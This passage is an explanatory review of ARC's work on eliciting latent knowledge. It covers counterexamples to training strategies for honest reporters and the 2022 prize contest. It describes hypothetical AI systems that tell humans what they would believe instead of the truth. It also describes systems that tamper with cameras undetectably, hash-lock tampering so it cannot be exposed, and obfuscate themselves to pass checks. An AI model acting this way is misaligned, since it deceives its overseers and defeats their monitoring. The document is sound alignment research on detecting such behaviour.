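Humans who lack the concepts to understand an attack could learn those concepts. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could make this much faster. The operator would then use the new knowledge to plan attacks and label the results, and a reporter that relies only on the original human net would get those labels wrong.

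The assistants might themselves be dangerous. Proposals such as debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling try to prevent this by training AI systems only on tasks that break down into pieces small enough for people to evaluate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. Christiano had looked for obstacles to the proposals and thought the most severe difficulties were those that remain even if they work.

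The counterexample is that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Science changes human beliefs only in steps that people understand, while gradient descent isn't limited to such steps. There is no particular reason why both should need the same resources to acquire the same knowledge. Science may be more efficient for some kinds of knowledge, but the breaker needs only one kind that is useful for tampering and that gradient descent acquires much more efficiently. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would take significantly more resources to train.

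Because the strategy has to be competitive, the assistants may run out of budget before teaching people everything the predictor knows. The bad reporter does the best inference it can in the best human-understandable net the budget allows. It answers every training question correctly as far as people and their assistants can tell, but it misses attacks that exploit anything outside that net.

Christiano and colleagues say in a note that this counterexample seems at least superficially plausible. A builder could overturn it with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They did not see how to make that argument, or how to force a contradiction from a breaker who answers "no" whenever asked whether people could have learned a given fact in a given way. This makes the counterexample hard to refute, but an important step in it depends on accepting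 the breaker's answers.

### Imitative generalization and ontology mismatch

If gradient descent is the cheaper way to learn about the world, people could use it to decide what to believe. Imitative generalization is a speculative scheme for doing this. Let *z* be a proposed change to the human Bayes net, *x* a situation and *y* what happened next. The scheme trains a model to imitate how people, helped by AI assistants, would predict *y* if they accepted *z*. It then searches for the *z* that maximizes

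log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where both probabilities are human judgments and the sum runs over the training data. The first term measures how plausible people find the change before they see the data, and the second measures how well they would have predicted the data after accepting it. The first term counts against far-fetched rules that happen to fit. A person who has adopted the winning change then operates the vault and labels the footage.

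The search uses the computation that would have trained the ordinary predictor. If it works, it finds the best Bayes net available with that much computation, which may be better than anything science could reach with the same amount. In that case, a reporter limited to what science could reach would get some of the new labels wrong.

The builder hopes that the winning change will add something such as a theory of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, known as the ontology mismatch counterexample, the best net has no such nodes. It might also keep the names but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopt this net can predict the footage very well but cannot label anything except the footage.

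Christiano and colleagues work out a precise case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules about their neighbors. The humans see only counts of live cells and explain them in terms of objects, including one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor represents possible histories of individual cells and has no nodes for objects. To translate correctly between the two, one has to look for the pattern of cells that makes up each object. People who adopted the predictor's net could forecast the counts, but they would have to discover these patterns before they could answer questions about objects.

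Such a clean mismatch helps with thinking, but ARC doesn't expect it in practice. If an AI did reason about atoms where people reason about solid bodies, people might do well by tracking how the atoms make up the bodies. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than ours, such as principles of sociology that predict events without reference to any individual's beliefs. ARC worries most about messy mismatches, where the AI's computation doesn't correspond to anything people would recognize as an abstraction. For example, researchers could recognize some structures in large language models but not many others, though ARC thought these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had located yet.

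*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives reasons to expect less mismatch. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks appear to contain representations of human concepts, and different networks seem to converge on similar ones. This evidence makes a severe mismatch less likely, but it can't meet a worst-case standard, which requires ruling one out.

They also prove a condition for one agent's concept to be a function of another's. Suppose two agents assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each explains the relationship between them by a hidden variable. Once the hidden variable is known, neither observation carries further information about the other. The first agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable he uses, exactly when *X*₁ alone determines her variable and *X*₂ alone does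 too. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because it can be determined from either of two distant parts of the gas. The condition is necessary because the second agent could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his hidden variable.

The diamond example doesn't fit this condition well. If the two observations are stretches of footage, undetectable tampering means that neither determines whether the diamond is there. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the questions for which people most need an honest reporter, and even where a translation exists, training still has to find it.

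### The recipe of simulating the labeling process

In situation *x*, people and their helpers produce the label *L*(*x*), and the reporter gives the answer *r*(*x*). Training rewards the reporter for making *r*(*x*) match *L*(*x*). A reporter that computes *L* matches perfectly, however sophisticated *L* is. In the operator strategy, *L* also depends on intentions that the reporter can't see and has to infer. The breaker then only needs the simulator to do as well as the direct translator.

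This gives a recipe against the family of strategies whose only signal is labels from a process of bounded cost:

1. Work out what the labelers and their helpers could learn within the budget.
2. Choose a world where the predictor relies on a fact beyond their reach, and where a plan can use that fact to steal the diamond without their noticing.
3. Let the bad reporter compute the answer that the labeling process would give.
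4. Ask whether the diamond is in the room after the theft.

The bad reporter says "yes", even though the predictor's forecast depends on the theft. Ontology mismatch fits the recipe less directly, because the builder can't get the better labels. The only labels available come from people who use a net they understand, and a reporter can simulate those people.

If there is a suitable fact that no labeling process within a given budget can determine, then a single world is a counterexample to every strategy with that budget, and we don't need to construct a new one for each strategy.

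Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this counterexample. They represent the environment and the agent's beliefs as causal diagrams, and call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable, whether the evaluator is a human or some other mechanism. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it, training may produce the evaluation simulator, unless the training strategy favors some of the agents that perform optimally in training over others.

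The proof shows that correct labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, which was already the convincing part of the recipe. It assumes that the evaluator fails somewhere. It also assumes that the human and the AI use the same variables, so it doesn't address ontology mismatch. Finally, the theorem requires a strategy that has no preference among optimal agents, so it doesn't apply to a strategy whose inductive bias (its tendency to learn some models over others that fit equally well) favors honesty.

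Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for imperfect labels. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that remains optimal under all changes to the environment is dishonest. Christiano and colleagues were less worried about mistakes, reasoning that if training favored the honest reporter with perfect labels, it would still do so with sufficiently few errors. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, and people could recheck or discard the few examples that pushed training toward the simulator. The two views are compatible because the theorem covers only agents that score as high as possible on the flawed labels, while Christiano and colleagues hoped that a preference for honesty would outweigh a slightly worse score.

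### Which steps rest on judgment

The recipe meets most of the criteria on the checklist for informal barriers. The source of the reporter's training signal usually shows whether a strategy belongs to the family. But every real training procedure has some inductive bias in addition to its labels, so the family has to be limited to strategies whose argument for the reporter's honesty rests on the labels alone. If a builder keeps the same labels but argues that gradient descent will find the direct translator first, that strategy is outside the family.

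The strategies that ARC examined belong to this class. Christiano and colleagues believed that debate, amplification and imitative generalization would not solve ELK even if every other objection to them could be overcome. The recipe also doesn't produce counterexamples where it shouldn't. If people can check every question they will ever ask, there is no suitable fact for the second step, and a reporter that simulates them is honest.

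The argument that a simulator fits the labels applies to every strategy that improves the training data, including strategies nobody has proposed. The second step of the recipe, however, depends on judging that a predictor could use a fact that no practical labeling process would uncover. This is easy to believe when observers are unaided, but harder to assess when they have excellent AI assistants, since nobody knows how much those assistants could teach them or what resources that would take.

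### What changes without competitiveness

With unlimited resources, people and their assistants could learn everything relevant that the predictor knows. A reporter that simulated them would then give the same answers as the direct translator wherever the predictor knew the truth, so it would no longer be a bad reporter. To give a counterexample in this case, the breaker would need a fact that people could never learn, however much time and help they had. The counterexample about gradient descent and science does not include such a fact.

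The same limit applies to a proposal in the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*. The proposal would reward the AI during training for using a human-compatible ontology, which would address ontology mismatch at its source. The reply was that this is uncompetitive, because gradient descent may be more efficient than science. That objection leaves open whether the resulting system would be honest.

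The assistant strategy might therefore still work for a developer who could afford to spend many times the usual amount, though the problems with debate and amplification that ARC had set aside could still make it fail. How many times the usual amount it would take is an empirical question that can't be answered from the argument.

### Inspecting the finished model

Christiano and colleagues argued that a competitive solution might still be possible even if science can't find the predictor's Bayes net within the budget. People don't have to rediscover the net, because training has already produced it, and they can examine it directly to see how it makes its predictions.

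*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares this to aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the results into video. Working out the rules of the simulation unaided might take civilization tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the running code to the people in the video might take only a few. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. If people could recognize it quickly, they might be able to define a loss function that trains a reporter to use it.

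Beyond this hope, ARC wanted a description of how people would recognize the right match for any net a breaker might give them. The procedure could be far too slow to use, as long as a team of people could carry it out given enough time. Without such a description, the builder still faces the original problem, with a net that predicts well, some labeled examples, and a search that may return a human simulator. ARC calls this narrower problem ontology identification. ARC was very uncertain whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, since predictors that learn or optimize might pose further problems.

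Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough; a solution would also need a regularizer or some other inductive bias that favors the direct translator. They turned to penalties based on the reporter's parameters and computation, which can differ between reporters that give identical answers in training. An informal barrier can reasonably redirect research in this way. ARC remained open to a surprising data strategy but held new ones to a higher standard.

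ARC also kept these methods in its plans for practical work. It advised pushing debate and amplification as far as possible and combining them with deliberately tricky inputs, which might catch many bad reporters. Where possible, it would train some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that the predictor could not reliably predict what the human evaluators could detect.

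## Paper counterexamples to strategies that penalize dishonest reporters

With a regularizer, training minimizes the question-answering loss plus a penalty:

loss(*r*) + λ·*R*(*r*),

where *r* is the reporter, *R* measures the feature that the builder wants to discourage, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Christiano and colleagues assume error-free labels, so the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, and training favors whichever has the lower *R*. Increasing λ widens the gap between them but can't change which one is ahead. The builder therefore needs an *R* that is lower for the direct translator, and the breaker needs a world where it is lower for some bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues play this out for five penalties.

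### Complexity

A human simulator must contain the human's entire model of the world, because it does inference in that model. A direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's net, not the relationships between concepts. This suggests penalizing complexity, for example with weight decay, which keeps parameters small, or early stopping, which ends training before the model becomes complex. The builder can also train a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator then needs rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the whole human model.

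The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, but the translator's also depends on the predictor's net and has no obvious upper limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation is short if the predictor models solid bodies, longer if it models molecules, and longer still if it models atoms or fields.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, whatever the predictor, and the translator takes 10 bits per node of the predictor's net.

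| Nodes in the predictor's net | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | The penalty favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |

Asking only narrow questions raises the threshold without removing it. If the translator then needed 0.1 bits per node, the simulator would need fewer bits than the translator above 10 million nodes instead of above 100,000.

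The argument works only if the translator's complexity keeps growing. If it leveled off at 800,000 bits, the penalty would favor the translator at every size. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that existing neural networks are already complicated enough inside for translation to be complicated too.

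They left the exact complexity measure open because they expected essentially all measures to fail in the same way. A different measure would change the numbers in the table, but the breaker would respond with a larger predictor.

### Computation time

To answer even one question, the simulator has to do inference in the whole human net, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The builder might therefore penalize computation time. At first this seems to fail for the same reason as before. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the answer depends on many of them, reading them takes a lot of computation even if each one takes very little.

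But the simulator's running time isn't necessarily fixed, because it does the best inference it can, and better inference on hard questions takes more computation. The translator reuses inference that the predictor has to do anyway, and a larger predictor may give it more to reuse. So the breaker must also assume that the training questions don't require hard inference in the human net. The simulator's running time then stays constant, and a large enough predictor again makes translation slower than simulation.

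Exact inference is sometimes hard, because the world contains problems like recovering a text from its encrypted form. But such problems give the translator an advantage only if it can solve them and the simulator can't, and both might fail to recover an encrypted text.

To overcome this counterexample, the builder would need training questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for a reporter that uses the predictor's work. Direct translation would also have to save more time, relative to the complexity it adds, than any other change to the simulator. Penalizing time alone isn't enough, because the fastest way to fit a training set may be to memorize a table of answers, which is useless for new questions.

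Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, and they could not rule out a clever dataset that would meet these conditions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* leaves this possibility open in its rules for new strategies. The breaker may assume that human questioners can't think of questions that require hard inference, but must allow that the algorithm's designer might find a trick for generating them.

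### Dependence on late variables

The predictor computes the future footage last. A human simulator needs that footage, while a direct translator needs only the events that lead to it. The builder can let the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, and penalize it for all the computation that produces them. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

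Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterward the screen rips. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the footage will show the rip.

The breaker points out that this penalty rewards any reporter that finds a way to stop early. If computing another node takes a lot of computation, it is worth searching for an argument that already settles the answer. An honest reporter would say that the diamond is safe only after finding an argument that it is, but a faster reporter would also say so after finding an argument that the human will *believe* it is.

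Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, it is already certain that no human will think the diamond was stolen, even though the thief may or may not take it. The bad reporter stops there and says that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data, training may select a reporter that uses it.

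Unlike the original human simulator, this reporter also looks for arguments about the diamond itself. It must encode some information about direct translation, and it gives false answers when its shortcut fails.

### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular language. It might detect a diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, and this test would produce nonsense in a predictor whose nodes represent other things. A human simulator reads only the nodes for the footage and actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The builder can penalize this generality by adding the term

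log(number of predictors with which the reporter works)

to the penalty for complexity or computation time.

The term has some justification. Someone who already knows the human model learns a lot about the predictor from a description of how the two correspond. The translator's parameters can therefore serve both as a reporter and as a partial description of the predictor. Together, the predictor and translator may take fewer parameters to describe than the predictor and simulator, even if the translator is more complex than the simulator.

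Nobody can count predictors directly, so Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode searches for the simplest alternative predictor for which the reporter's answers still seem plausible to a human. The penalty is large if this alternative is much simpler than the real predictor. The plausibility test must include conditional probabilities, such as how likely a block is to stay where it was a moment ago. Without them, the search would find a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens, and almost any reporter could give plausible answers about that.

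The breaker responds with a bad reporter that stores a description of its predictor and makes a random spot check against it before each answer. The reporter simulates the human if the check succeeds and outputs nonsense if it fails. It now works with only one predictor and does little extra computation, so its main overhead is the memory that holds the description.

We can extend the invented numbers to include the new term. Let the predictor take *K* bits to describe, and count one bit of the new term as one bit of complexity. The simulator without a check works with nearly all of the 2*ᴷ* predictors of that length, so the new term adds about *K* bits. The simulator with a check avoids the new term but needs about *K* bits to memorize the predictor. Either way, the total is about 1,000,000 + *K* bits. If we assume the translator works with only one predictor, its total is just its own 10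 bits per node, or 10,000,000 bits for a million nodes.

- If the predictor takes 20 bits per node to describe, *K* is 20,000,000. The simulator's total is 21,000,000, and the translator wins.
- If a few rules generate the whole net and *K* is only 50,000, the simulator's total is 1,050,000, and the simulator wins.

Translation usually seems much simpler than the predictor itself, and Christiano and colleagues saw significant promise in this penalty for that case. To defeat the penalty, the breaker needs a predictor that is enormous but simple to describe.

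### A huge predictor with simple rules

A net that simulates the Game of Life is such a predictor. A live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has a billion cell states over 1,000 steps, all governed by these few rules. A net that computes all of these states can still have a short description because it reuses the same parameters for every cell and step.

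The humans in ARC's example count the live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 region and know objects only by their behavior. They know, for instance, that a region in confused activity emits a diagonally moving object, called D, on 2% of steps. To find out whether there is a D at some place and time, the translator looks up D's cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The simulator works out which objects a human would infer from the predicted counts.

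Suppose the human's objects consist of more and more cells. The translator has to store every cell of every pattern, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator only stores how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues expect that description to grow more slowly. The translator's running time also grows, because it has to compare every cell in a pattern with the grid. Christiano and colleagues assume that human observations become coarser as objects get larger, so the simulator's inference from those observations slows down less.

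For large enough objects, the simulator is therefore simpler and faster than the translator. The rules of the game haven't changed, so memorizing them for a spot check adds almost no complexity or computation. The penalties on complexity, computation time and working with many predictors all fail in this same world.

These growth rates are assumptions that a builder could question. A pattern needs cell-by-cell storage only if it has no shorter description, and a large object built from repeated parts probably has one. The short description of the predictor is also incomplete, because a good predictor must encode which starting states are likely as well as the rules. If the world contains people, that includes all the information the predictor contains about human psychology, so *K* can't be very small.

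Christiano and colleagues reply that this knowledge doesn't help the translator, because both reporters fully describe how the human answers questions. Both therefore compress the human part of the predictor equally well, and any advantage for the translator has to come from the rest of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the objection can save the penalty, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

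### Inconsistency across inputs

The reporters so far handle each input separately. A human simulator gives a convincing account of each situation without regard for what it has said about others, so inconsistencies between its answers may reveal that it is simulating a human. If two plans are nearly identical but only one leaves a visible trace of tampering, a reporter that mentions tampering only for that plan is probably a human simulator.

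Christiano and colleagues also give a subtler, numerical example. A thief will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault intervenes. Across one set of plans, the vault stops the thief 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it alters the camera signal so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of these plans share a feature *X*, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, which can corrupt neighboring locations and so help with the tampering. People can see *X* but don't know what it does.

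Given *X*, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering, while a human would assign 1%. The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while a human would give it only about 2%.

When the diamond looks safe, a human would think it equally likely that the vault stopped the thief and that there was tampering. The human simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of all cases with *X*. It hardly ever reports both, since either one is enough to explain the footage. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defense in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts. Training could penalize the simulator for the unexplained negative correlation between the two reports.

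A bad reporter could start from the simulator's answers, search for features like *X* that produce suspicious correlations, and shift the answers to cancel them. The direction of the shift depends on whether a human would overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given *X*. The reporter could determine this by running the predictor on many inputs, but that would take a lot of computation, and the translator might then take less.

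The breaker gets around this with a model of intermediate size. If the human net has size *N* and the predictor's net has size 10¹²*N*, a model of size 2*N* might reveal the relevant human errors. The bad reporter could run this model many times and still use far less computation than the translator. The bad reporter might even look more consistent than an honest one, because it can push the correlations past zero in the direction that scores better on the checks.

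Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. But they also describe a reason for hope from complexity theory. A single prover questioned by a verifier can work out the most convincing reply with a polynomial amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate have a much harder time deceiving the verifier, because each must give answers that fit the other's without knowing which questions the other received. In general, they can't work out how to do this even in exponential time. A reporter faces a similar difficulty if training compares its answers on randomly chosen inputs, so honesty might be the least computationally demanding way to stay consistent.

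The authors called their case against consistency penalties "very far from watertight". They thought it quite possible that some check would give the direct translator a large computational advantage. To refute a particular check, someone would have to write out the check and the cheating strategy precisely, then verify that the strategy scores well.

### One counterexample or several

All the counterexamples rely on a large gap between the predictor's net and the human's, but they use different features of the world and different bad reporters.

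| What the builder penalizes | What the breaker assumes about the world | Bad reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows | Human simulator |
| Computation time | Translation takes ever more work, and training requires no hard inference in the human net | Human simulator |
| Dependence on late variables | The human's belief is sometimes predictable before the truth is | Reporter that stops when it can establish either |
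| Working with many predictors | The huge predictor has a short description | Human simulator with a spot check |
| Inconsistency across inputs | A small intermediate model reveals human errors | Human simulator that hides suspicious correlations |

*Prizes for ELK proposals* lists most of these assumptions together, along with several about undetectable tampering. A new strategy has to work in a world with all the listed features at once, unless the builder can show that some of them are impossible or contradict one another. No item specifically concerns consistency checks.

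A world with all of these features defeats each of the listed penalties separately, but not necessarily combinations of them. Suppose the translator scores 3 on each of two penalties, one bad reporter scores 1 and 10, and another scores 10 and 1. Either penalty alone favors a bad reporter, but their sum favors the translator, which totals 6 while each bad reporter totals 11. But if a single bad reporter scores lower than the translator on both penalties, no positively weighted sum of the two favors the translator.

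In the Game of Life example, the breaker can defeat three of the penalties with a single dishonest reporter, a human simulator with a spot check. Under ARC's assumptions, this reporter is simpler and faster than the translator, and it works with only one predictor. Weighted combinations of the three penalties therefore fail too.

The penalty on late variables is harder to include. Its bad reporter can translate and also uses shortcuts, so it is probably more complex than the translator, and a strong enough complexity penalty would count against it. Christiano and colleagues mention a variant that reports the diamond is safe as soon as it can show that a human is unlikely to be confident of the opposite, which might require no translation. But the breaker would still have to show that this variant can predict human beliefs from early variables simply enough to beat the translator over the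 whole training set.

Builders can also train many reporters, each with a different regularizer, instead of adding the penalties together. ARC's practical advice was to do this and distrust a plan if any reporter reports tampering. This requires only one honest reporter for each problem, but it stops working if training rewards some reporters for raising false alarms. To defeat the ensemble, the breaker needs one world where every reporter fails. The Game of Life would be enough if the ensemble used only the three penalties that the Game of Life defeats.

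### Combinations that had no clear counterexample

Christiano and colleagues considered three more elaborate approaches the most promising, and said that these had no clear counterexamples.

One proposal uses bad reporters that already contain a direct translator. If researchers knew which shortcuts such a reporter used, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with those shortcuts, then remove the shortcuts and keep the translator. Since they don't know the shortcuts in advance, ARC suggested using imitative generalization, which searches for information that people can use to make good predictions. People with AI assistance would use this information to do as well as possible on the penalized training task, then use the same information to answer honestly. ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties could force a typical bad reporter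 to rely on translation in this way. The method also has to put the information in a form people can use, which may make it uncompetitive.

Another combination of strategies addresses the case where a simple predictor defeats the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. If the predictor is simple, the translator might be made simpler too. Instead of specifying exactly which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, it could state a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. A search would then find a definition consistent with those facts. With the invented numbers, this might reduce the translator's length from 10,000,000 bits to less than the simulator's 1,050,000. But the search must also exclude definitions that amount to "whatever a human would call a diamond", and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether any simple restriction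 could do that.

Christiano and colleagues were most interested in an approach that compares the reasons why reporters are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers might meet this expectation because the predictor has strongly connected neurons for the two facts. A human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. If researchers could trace these reasons, they could favor reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. But Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good account of what a reason is or how to use one in training.

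The lack of counterexamples to these ideas is weak evidence that they work, because a breaker can't construct a precise failure for a strategy that nobody has specified precisely. But the lack of counterexamples also means the refutations of individual penalties don't apply to these ideas.

### How far the refutations reach

The evidence against these strategies varies across the three grades of negative result. Complexity penalties face a recipe: for any particular measure of complexity, the breaker can defeat the penalty by choosing a large enough predictor. The Game of Life example comes close to a fixed case against combinations of complexity, computation time and working with many predictors, but only if the assumed growth rates hold. The penalty on late variables has a specific counterexample, while the case against consistency penalties is still only a sketch. For regularizers as a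 whole, there is only a list of refuted or doubtful strategies.

This would be hard to improve on without defining the family more narrowly. In principle, a regularizer could assign zero to the correct translation and one to everything else, and it would work in every world where a correct translation exists. Nobody knows how to compute it, but its existence in principle means that a barrier can't apply to all regularizers. To establish a narrower barrier, someone would have to explain why every regularizer that people can compute without already knowing the translation favors some bad reporter.

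The recipe of simulating the labeling process doesn't provide that explanation. It guarantees a reporter that fits the labels, but here the bad reporter also has to score better on the penalty, and nothing guarantees this for a penalty that nobody has proposed yet. *Prizes for ELK proposals* recommends that breakers imagine a model that deliberately chooses its outputs to minimize whatever loss the builder has written down. This helps the breaker look for a counterexample, but the builder can still win by showing that regularization disfavors such a model.

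Christiano and colleagues saw their results as grounds for optimism. They had first thought that the core of the problem was to find any loss function that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. They changed their minds because several penalties seemed able to do this for the simplest version of the simulator, and the breaker needed additional assumptions to defeat them. They therefore doubted that there was a fundamental difficulty at all, and would have considered a counterexample that cleanly captured one to be major progress. Christiano gave a 25% chance that progress within a year would qualitatively change the picture.

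The same record of failures could also come from a family that contains no solution, as in the program-synthesis task of returning *x* unchanged, where a short argument showed that the failures would never end. Christiano and colleagues had no such argument about penalties, so their refutations gave good reason to reject the simple versions but much less reason to expect every combination to fail.

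## The 2022 prize contest as a wider search for strategies

Three researchers wrote the ELK report, so its failed strategies may only show what three people happened to think of. In January and February 2022, ARC paid outsiders to look for more strategies. If many people working independently ran into the same few counterexamples, those counterexamples would probably apply to many strategies beyond those in the report. If the known counterexamples didn't defeat some entries, the breaker would have to find new ones.

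### What an entry had to survive

*Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. An entry qualified if the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it, even if the entry did not solve ELK. ARC offered $5,000 for a qualifying entry and $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break, with amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew and for new counterexamples. If several people submitted a similar idea during the contest, ARC might publish it with a counterexample, which later entries then also had to handle.

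The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC would have given another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final total of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for $274,000 altogether. Nobody won $50,000, and the prizes averaged about $7,800.

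### More sensors and more experiments

Some of the counterexamples on the contest's list came from *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a recent Alignment Research Center post. In it, Christiano restated suggestions by David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, then looked for cases where they would fail. The suggestions rest on the hopes that some further sensor or experiment would reveal any tampering and that hidden tampering resembles tampering people can see.

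Suppose people install extra cameras that the predictor never learned to forecast, and show the footage only to the labelers. A human simulator can also predict what those cameras record and report what a person would conclude from all the footage. This takes little extra computation if the AI can easily work out where the cameras are.

People could instead train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, then use it to predict the readings of sensors that nobody built. But every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. If the model detects that a described sensor doesn't exist, it may infer that something odd has happened to the dataset, and its prediction may be unrelated to what the sensor would have shown. In Christiano's most extreme case, even real sensors are useless, because tiny machines have replaced the objects in the room with copies. If someone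 breaks an egg, the machines make a cracking sound and produce a yolk.

Experiments after the event need working sensors and actuators, and the AI may control both. An AI that designs experiments might also propose one that does the tampering itself, which would make an untouched vault look suspicious. The builder could reply that exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. Christiano imagines a case where tampering that took 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to expose. A simple attempt then takes 200 steps and another 10 to expose, so 210 steps are enough to tamper with an untouched vault and reveal it. Tampering that took 3,100 steps would take 300 to expose, so the thoroughly compromised vault would look safer than the untouched one.

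The hope that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering fails if the AI's plan is brittle. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. Suppose the AI first installs a device that shuts itself off unless the hash of the AI's next 50,000 actions equals a value chosen in advance. Changing even one of those actions to make the tampering visible would then prevent the tampering altogether.

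Christiano claimed only that such failures are possible, without estimating their probability, but that was enough under the worst-case standard. Contest entries had to work even in a world where no later action reveals the tampering and where undetectable tampering does not resemble the kind people could detect. ARC also paid Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made.

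### Entries that a modified human simulator defeats

ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions into families by the counterexamples that defeat them. Two families received only honorable mentions because ARC thought its existing assumptions were enough to defeat them.

One of these rewards reporters whose answers vary. When the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is safe, only the direct translator's answers differ between the two cases. Training could therefore favor answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes. The breaker's reporter uses that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a human would consider consistent with the footage, then describes that world. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but don't track the truth.

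The other family penalizes a reporter for being useful in predicting people, because another AI should be able to use the human model inside a simulator to predict other human behavior, such as how people answer when they are unsure. The breaker responds by obfuscating the simulator, scrambling its program so that it gives the same answers but other programs can't reuse its parts. Two entries extended the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors to reporters that someone could easily modify to do so, and obfuscation defeated those entries too.

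Both counterexamples work the same way. Let *S* and *T* be the complexity or computation required by the human simulator and the direct translator, and let *c* be the amount added by a modification that lets the simulator pass the new test. The modified simulator still has the advantage if *S* + *c* < *T*. In the invented example used for the complexity penalty, *S* is 1,000,000 bits and *T* is 10,000,000 bits for a million nodes, so the breaker can add almost 9,000,000 bits. Entrants had to allow for an arbitrarily large gap between *S* and *T*, so a modification with any fixed *c* succeeds once the gap is large enough.

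One commenter objected that obfuscation requires a lot of computation. For strong obfuscation of a standard encryption function, the commenter cited an estimate of 18 petabytes of storage and 272 years for a single run. Christiano replied that the overhead would be a constant factor, so a large enough gap could still absorb it. ARC also thought that much weaker obfuscation would defeat the actual entries. Christiano's reply is valid under the contest's rules, but it shows how much these counterexamples depend on a gap with no upper limit. If translation took only ten times as much computation as simulation, many of the modifications might require too much computation.

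ARC also answered several other kinds of proposal more briefly:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on the judgments of increasingly careful overseers and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth | The reporter imitates an overseer better than any in training, who still misses some tampering |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | Realistic simulations are too hard to build, and honesty in them may not carry over to the real world |
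| Hide random parts of the input | A modified simulator gives the best answer it can from what remains |
| Reward answers that help a person predict the footage | The human simulator has already predicted the footage, so its answers help more |
| Keep the reporters that agree with one another | Some must already be direct translators, and training may favor simulators that agree even more |

### Entries that needed a new assumption

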